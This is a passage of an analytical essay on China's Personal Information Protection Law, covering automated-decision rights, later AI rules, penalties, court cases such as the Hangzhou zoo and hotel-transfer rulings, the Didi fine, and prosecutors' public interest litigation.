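European law is also clearer about what an explanation must contain. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month. Under the ruling, the customer must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's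 right to an explanation. The PIPL requires the lender only to "explain the matter", so a Chinese lender could try to offer just a general sentence about creditworthiness.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which companies may use automated decisions. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help online lenders. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree.

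China's law is broader than the GDPR in other respects. It requires even minor automated decisions to produce fair results and, unlike the GDPR, has a specific rule on personalised prices. The EU regulates recommendation feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling.

### Decisions by the state

Article 24 also applies to public bodies. Xixin Wang derives this from Article 33, which extends the PIPL to state organs unless a special provision applies. None exists for automated decisions, so people have the same rights to an explanation and a human decision against public bodies as against companies. Wang writes that Chinese authorities already use automation in areas including public health, courts, policing, financial regulation and social credit.

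In practice the rights have had little effect. Wang reports that no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision. His main example is a 2022 scandal in Henan province. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a phone code coloured green, yellow or red determined whether a person could travel or enter buildings. Local officials turned people's codes red to keep them from protesting about a banking fraud. After a public outcry, the authorities demoted a few low-ranking officials, and Wang concludes that the PIPL looked more or less powerless against the state.

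The scandal is good evidence of weak accountability but a poor test of Article 24. The health code system as a whole fits the definition of automated decision-making, because it assessed people's health risk and restricted their movements. But these particular codes turned red because officials abused the system, and a right to a human decision does little to protect people from abuse by the officials who run it.

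### Later rules on AI

China's later AI rules add duties for particular technologies. The first are the provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. Fangda Partners' *Deploy a Global AI Based Recruitment Tool in China* (2024) lists five types of service that they cover:

- generation and synthesis of content
- personalised push
- sorting and selection
- search and filtering
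- scheduling

The first type covers chatbots that fall outside Article 73(2). But the provisions concern online services to the public, and providers must register an algorithm with the CAC only if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Fangda explains that a service is not considered public if its users are employees of corporate clients. A hiring tool that only a company's recruiters use would therefore not need registration, but Article 24 would still apply if the tool rejected candidates automatically.

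The provisions are more specific than the PIPL about feeds. According to Bird & Bird's *AI Governance in China*, users must be able to select or remove the labels that a service attaches to their personal traits. The provisions also protect minors, older people, consumers and platform workers. An article from the University of Essex suggests that employee representatives could use the rules on labels and explanations against oppressive management software. That would be most useful to couriers, because algorithms often set their routes and deadlines.

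China has had interim measures for generative AI since August 2023. Gong (2023) explains in *What You Need to Know About China's New Generative AI Measures* that providers must use lawful training data, get consent for any personal information in it unless a law allows its use without consent, and take steps to prevent discrimination. They must also protect what users type in and answer requests to correct or delete personal data. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The measures give users no new right to refuse an automated decision, so someone rejected by a bank's AI system still has to rely on Article 24 of the PIPL.

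Dorwart's four texts all predate these measures. Readers might attribute two articles about the measures to him, but both are by others. The Bird & Bird article is credited to James Gong, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) is a guest post about the April 2023 draft.

China still has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) describes a growing set of narrower rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Requirements for ethics reviews followed in March 2026, with outside experts involved for some high-risk systems. Rules on AI companions, added in July 2026, require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to guard against emotional dependence.

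Bird & Bird considers the data protection parts of the earlier AI rules essentially a restatement of the PIPL. This makes Article 24 more important than its three short paragraphs suggest, but courts and regulators have concentrated on other matters. The Beijing Internet Court has held that facial data in a face-swapping app are personal information under the PIPL, but it did not interpret Article 24 in that ruling. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications. Legal 500 lists its priorities as missing registrations, weak security reviews, poor control of training data, missing labels and false or harmful content.

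## Can people in China enforce these rights?

People in China can sue under the PIPL and sometimes win, but regulators and prosecutors do most of the enforcing. Dorwart expected this in his paper on the courts, and later events mostly support his view, although he collected too few cases to establish it. The law is much harder to use against the state than against a company.

### Penalties and lawsuits

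With no independent data protection authority, enforcement falls to the CAC and several other regulators. In the Future of Privacy Forum's 2021 analysis, Dorwart and his co-authors describe two levels of penalty under Article 66:

- **Ordinary violations:** The regulator orders a correction, gives a warning and confiscates unlawful income. A handler that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, and the staff responsible may have to pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each.
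- **Serious violations:** The fine can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue.

The percentage matters only for companies with revenue above 1 billion yuan, because below that, 5% of revenue is less than 50 million yuan. According to Dorwart's analysis, the law does not specify whether the 5% applies to worldwide revenue.

Under Article 50, individuals can sue a handler that refuses a request, such as one to see or delete their data. Under Article 69, they can claim damages based on their loss or the handler's gain. If neither is clear, the court sets the amount.

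The reversed burden of proof applies to these claims, but it covers only fault. Suppose a woman starts getting scam calls that mention her recent orders from an online shop. She doesn't have to prove that the shop was careless with her data, but she still has to show that the data came from the shop, rather than from the courier or the payment company, and that she suffered harm.

When a violation affects many people, Article 70 of the adopted law allows lawsuits on their behalf by prosecutors, consumer organisations specified by law and organisations chosen by the CAC. The 2021 analysis says that regulators can sue too, which is another error carried over from the law's first draft.

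### Sixteen cases

The findings below come from the draft of Dorwart's paper on courts. Hart published the final version, which may differ, in May 2023 as a chapter of Matsumi, Hallinan and colleagues' *Data Protection and Privacy, Volume 15*.

Dorwart searched China Judgments Online, the official database of court decisions, and listed 16 cases from 2014 to 2021. Nine are civil or administrative disputes:

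| Dispute | Opponent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Camera pointed at a neighbour's door | Neighbour | Plaintiff won |
| Customer's address, phone number and WeChat name posted online | Dry cleaner | Plaintiff won |
| Boss took a worker's address from his job application and visited him at home | Boss | Plaintiff lost |
| App disclosed the maintenance record of a used car | App company | Plaintiff lost |
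| Platform reported a borrower's default to a government credit agency | Loan platform | Plaintiff lost |
| Employer demanded details of an employee's illness | Employer | Employee won |
| Zoo required face scans from annual pass holders | Zoo | Plaintiff won in part |
| Bureau refused to release information about someone else's divorce | Civil affairs bureau | Plaintiff lost |
| Town government named a man who had requested information | Town government | Plaintiff lost |

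Dorwart finds that courts did not generally favour either side and thinks the facts of each case mattered most. The app company won because it had collected the record lawfully and removed identifying details. The employee won because the company's own policy required only proof of illness, so the company did not need the details. Dorwart does find that plaintiffs did better against individuals than against companies or public offices, and better under the Civil Code's privacy article than under its data protection articles.

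The Hangzhou zoo case is the best known of the nine. The zoo switched from fingerprints to facial recognition to admit annual pass holders, and one of them sued under consumer law and for breach of contract. The court rejected the consumer claim because the zoo had been open about its requirements, but accepted the contract claim because the zoo had changed the terms on its own. The man got his money back, and the court ordered the zoo to delete his biometric data, but the zoo could go on scanning other visitors. Because he won under contract law, the case is weak evidence of how courts would apply a data protection statute. The Supreme People's Court later issued rules on facial recognition, which may have affected more people than the judgment.

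Prosecutors brought the remaining seven cases. Five are criminal prosecutions, mostly for buying or selling personal data. The other two are public interest claims, one against a delivery company employee who had sold customers' details and one against people who had broken into Baidu accounts. These cases show that the state acts against people who steal or trade personal data, but not whether an ordinary person can enforce a right.

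Dorwart concludes that courts play a secondary role to the ministries. Regulators set expectations for the big platforms and punish a few companies to warn the rest. Many private disputes go to mediation or end in a settlement. Courts also struggle to enforce their orders, especially against people with influence in local government. He still thinks courts are useful for settling small disputes, clarifying vague rules, and helping the central government apply national law in places its regulators seldom reach.

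### What the cases can support

Dorwart's argument about institutions is stronger than his case evidence. He doesn't give his search terms, the number of judgments he found or his reasons for choosing these 16. He acknowledges that most disputes never reach a judgment, which means the table leaves out people who got what they wanted by complaining or settling, and people who gave up. None of the courts applied the PIPL, which was not yet in force, so the cases can't show whether its reversed burden of proof helps plaintiffs.

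The table also gives little support to Dorwart's two patterns, though he may have read more judgments than he lists. He treats the dry cleaner as a private individual, which means plaintiffs won two of three cases against individuals and two of four against businesses. If the dry cleaner counts as a business, they won one of two against individuals and three of five against businesses, so the classification of a single case determines which group they did better against. Plaintiffs won one of the three cases based only on the privacy article and two of the five that involved the data protection articles.

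Dorwart's table lists at least four disputes between individuals and companies, involving the app, the loan platform, the employer and the zoo, although he also writes that Chinese data protection cases have not yet reached such disputes. In his conclusion, he writes more carefully that people mostly sue smaller opponents and not the major platforms, which the table supports.

### Didi

The regulators' most important case since then is against Didi, and it was the first one Dorwart wrote about. In a July 2021 piece for the Future of Privacy Forum, he and Zanfir-Fortuna predicted that the new framework would probably not be a "paper tiger". The CAC had just opened its review, but it had already stopped Didi from registering new users, and regulators had ordered 25 of its apps removed from app stores. Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna also suspected wider motives, such as steering Chinese companies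 away from American stock markets.

A year later, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. It found 16 violations, including taking almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, collecting 107 million pieces of facial recognition data without sufficient need, and storing 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text, according to the official statement translated by Webster (2022) in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. The law firm Reed Smith calculated that the fine was about 4.6% of Didi's annual revenue of 173.827 billion yuan. The 5% maximum would have been about 8.69 billion yuan.

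The forecast of tough enforcement was right, at least for Didi, but the case is a poor guide to everyday practice. The CAC described the penalty as different from a regular one. It had opened the case on national security grounds, and it kept its security findings secret. It announced no compensation for the users whose data Didi had taken.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang, in *The Didi Case and the Party's Influence over Data Enforcement*, objects that the CAC seems to have applied the PIPL retroactively. The size of the fine suggests it rests mainly on the PIPL's 5% rule, yet the conduct began in June 2015, more than six years before the law took effect. The CAC said in its statement that the violations continued after November 2021, which justifies applying the PIPL to the later months. But it did not divide the fine by period, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is for earlier conduct.

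Zhang connects this to the regulator, the CAC, which is also the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping and is unusually secretive. Companies have little protection against arbitrary decisions by the CAC. This is a more serious problem than the lack of independence that the 2021 analysis noted, because it concerns how the CAC uses its powers as well as its place in the government.

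### Suits by individuals since 2021

A Chinese customer has since won a PIPL case in the Guangzhou Internet Court against an international hotel group based in France, over data it sent abroad when he booked a room in Myanmar. According to Mayer Brown's *Guangzhou Internet Court issues the first decision on cross-border transfer* (2024), the court assessed the transfers separately. Those to the hotel in Myanmar and to the French company that ran the central reservation system were lawful without his consent, because both needed his data to honour the booking.

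The group had also sent his data to third parties abroad for marketing. The court held the group liable because the booking did not require the transfer and the group had not obtained his separate consent. According to Privacy World's *Court ruling in China on personal data transfer by international hotel chain* (2024), the court decided the case in September 2023 and released the ruling a year later, and such judgments generally don't bind later courts.

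The case fits Dorwart's expectation that courts would help clarify vague rules. The PIPL allows companies to handle personal information when "necessary" for a contract, and the court explained what that means for a hotel booking. The case fits less well with his doubt that individuals would pursue companies, since this plaintiff won against a multinational.

Such suits are becoming more common. The Beijing Internet Court received 113 disputes over personal information between October 2023 and October 2024, up from 58 in an earlier period, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). That is still a small number for a specialised court in a city of more than 20 million people. Chambers also reports that most litigation over personal information in China is public interest litigation.

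### Prosecutors

In public interest cases, prosecutors act for everyone affected, and no individual has to sue. Chambers counts more than 6,300 such cases on personal information in 2023. The number fell 21% to 5,061 in 2024, according to MLex's *Chinese prosecutors log 5,061 public-interest privacy cases in 2024* (2025). China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026) reports 4,086 in the first 11 months of 2025. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 4,460, roughly 12% below 2024.

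The decline doesn't necessarily mean weaker enforcement. A senior official at the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the top prosecution office, said the office was moving away from managing this work by case numbers, according to China Daily's *Public interest litigation grows steadily, top procuratorate says* (2026). The article gives figures for all fields, from pollution to food safety.

In the same figures, about 91.7% of public interest cases in 2025 were administrative, meaning that prosecutors were pressing a public authority to do its job rather than suing a company. Prosecutors normally begin with a formal recommendation and sue only if the authority does too little. More than 95% of administrative cases end before trial. If personal information cases divide in the same way, only about 340 of the 4,086 were civil.

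Prosecutors usually bring civil public interest cases on personal information alongside criminal charges. The legal scholar Yuqi Zhu collected 164 judgments in such cases and found that they had done so in 140. The case of the delivery company employee in Dorwart's table followed this pattern. Dorwart thought two other cases might start a trend of prosecutors suing large platforms. In 2021, Beijing prosecutors sued the company behind WeChat over child protection, and the video app Kuaishou settled a similar suit in Hangzhou. Zhu's count suggests that prosecutors still mostly pursue people who steal or sell data, although it leaves out settlements like Kuaishou's.

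Recent priorities also relate to everyday life. MLex's *China's top prosecutor highlights landmark public-interest cases on data protection* (2026) lists six model cases that the top prosecution office published in January 2026. They concern smart parking, facial recognition in housing compounds, fake job advertisements, doxxing (publishing someone's private details to harass them), leaked data about the dead, and misuse of tourists' information. Criminal law remains important too, as China prosecuted more than 5,400 people over personal information in the first 11 months of 2025.

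Lawmakers are also working on a separate law on public interest cases brought by prosecutors. Wei (2026) compares the October 2025 and June 2026 drafts in *Procuratorial Public Interest Litigation Law*. Under both drafts, the ordinary rules of civil and administrative procedure would apply to anything the law doesn't cover.

### Can the law restrain the state?

Rogier Creemers, one of the PIPL's translators, argued in EU Cyber Direct's *Data Protection in China* (2022) that the law mostly targets private industry and that state bodies have wide discretion as long as they are pursuing their statutory aims. He also sees a deeper difference from the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right against anyone who infringes it. Chinese law, in his view, has no meaningful concept of a fundamental right.

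Dorwart is more hopeful in the courts paper, where he argues that the law restricts some public bodies, particularly local ones, and that Chinese citizens can enforce their rights against them. His cases don't support the claim about enforcement. Plaintiffs lost both suits against government offices, and in one of them the plaintiff wanted information about another person, who was divorced. The bureau relied on data protection law to refuse him, which protected that person's privacy but didn't limit the state.

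DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), on the law's first draft, explains why suits against state bodies are difficult. In December 2020 China's top court added privacy and personal information disputes to its list of civil claims but not to its list of claims against administrative bodies. Courts cannot hear administrative suits about defence or foreign policy, and they avoid national security. Remedies against legislatures and courts are even more doubtful. The adopted law kept the draft's main remedy, in which a higher authority orders the offending body to correct its conduct and disciplines the officials responsible.

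Prosecutors have had more success than individuals. In Shanghai's Minhang district, doctors and ambulance workers sold details of people who had died, along with their relatives' contact details, to funeral businesses. District prosecutors found that doctors could use shared keys to open death reports from across the city, and sent the district health commission a recommendation in July 2025. According to China Daily's January 2026 report, the commission penalised the hospital, suspended doctors and tightened access to the records.

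The Minhang case supports Dorwart's point about local bodies, since the prosecutors made a district authority change its practice. But one part of the state was correcting another, over a leak that served no official purpose. Creemers's objection is strongest where the authorities use personal data for their own ends, as with surveillance, and the case didn't involve that.

### Is the law weak, and does it favour large firms?

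Soon after the law's adoption in 2021, Zhang argued in Project Syndicate that ministries and local governments could use their own rules to escape it, because it exempts handling with a "statutory basis" from the consent requirement. The text is stricter than she suggests. Article 34 requires state bodies to act within powers set by laws or administrative regulations, which only the national legislature and the State Council can issue, so a city's own rule isn't enough on paper. It is less certain that anyone will stop a city that relies on one, because people rarely win against public bodies.

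Zhang also expected weak enforcement, because local regulators have few staff and can call a company in for a talk instead of punishing it. The Didi fine is consistent with this, since a regulator can punish one famous company heavily while leaving thousands of others alone. Her worries that the law is weak and that the CAC is too powerful are also compatible.

Finally, she argues that the law may strengthen the technology giants it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, while small rivals may struggle to pay even for moving customers' data on request. She doubts that ByteDance, which grew by learning users' tastes from their data, could have challenged older companies under stricter rules.

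The argument is plausible, but Zhang offers no market data from China, and the law partly addresses the problem by putting extra duties on large platforms and requiring the CAC to write separate rules for small handlers. Enforcement can also help smaller companies. Didi lost market share while it was barred from taking new users, which gave smaller ride-hailing companies a chance to win them.
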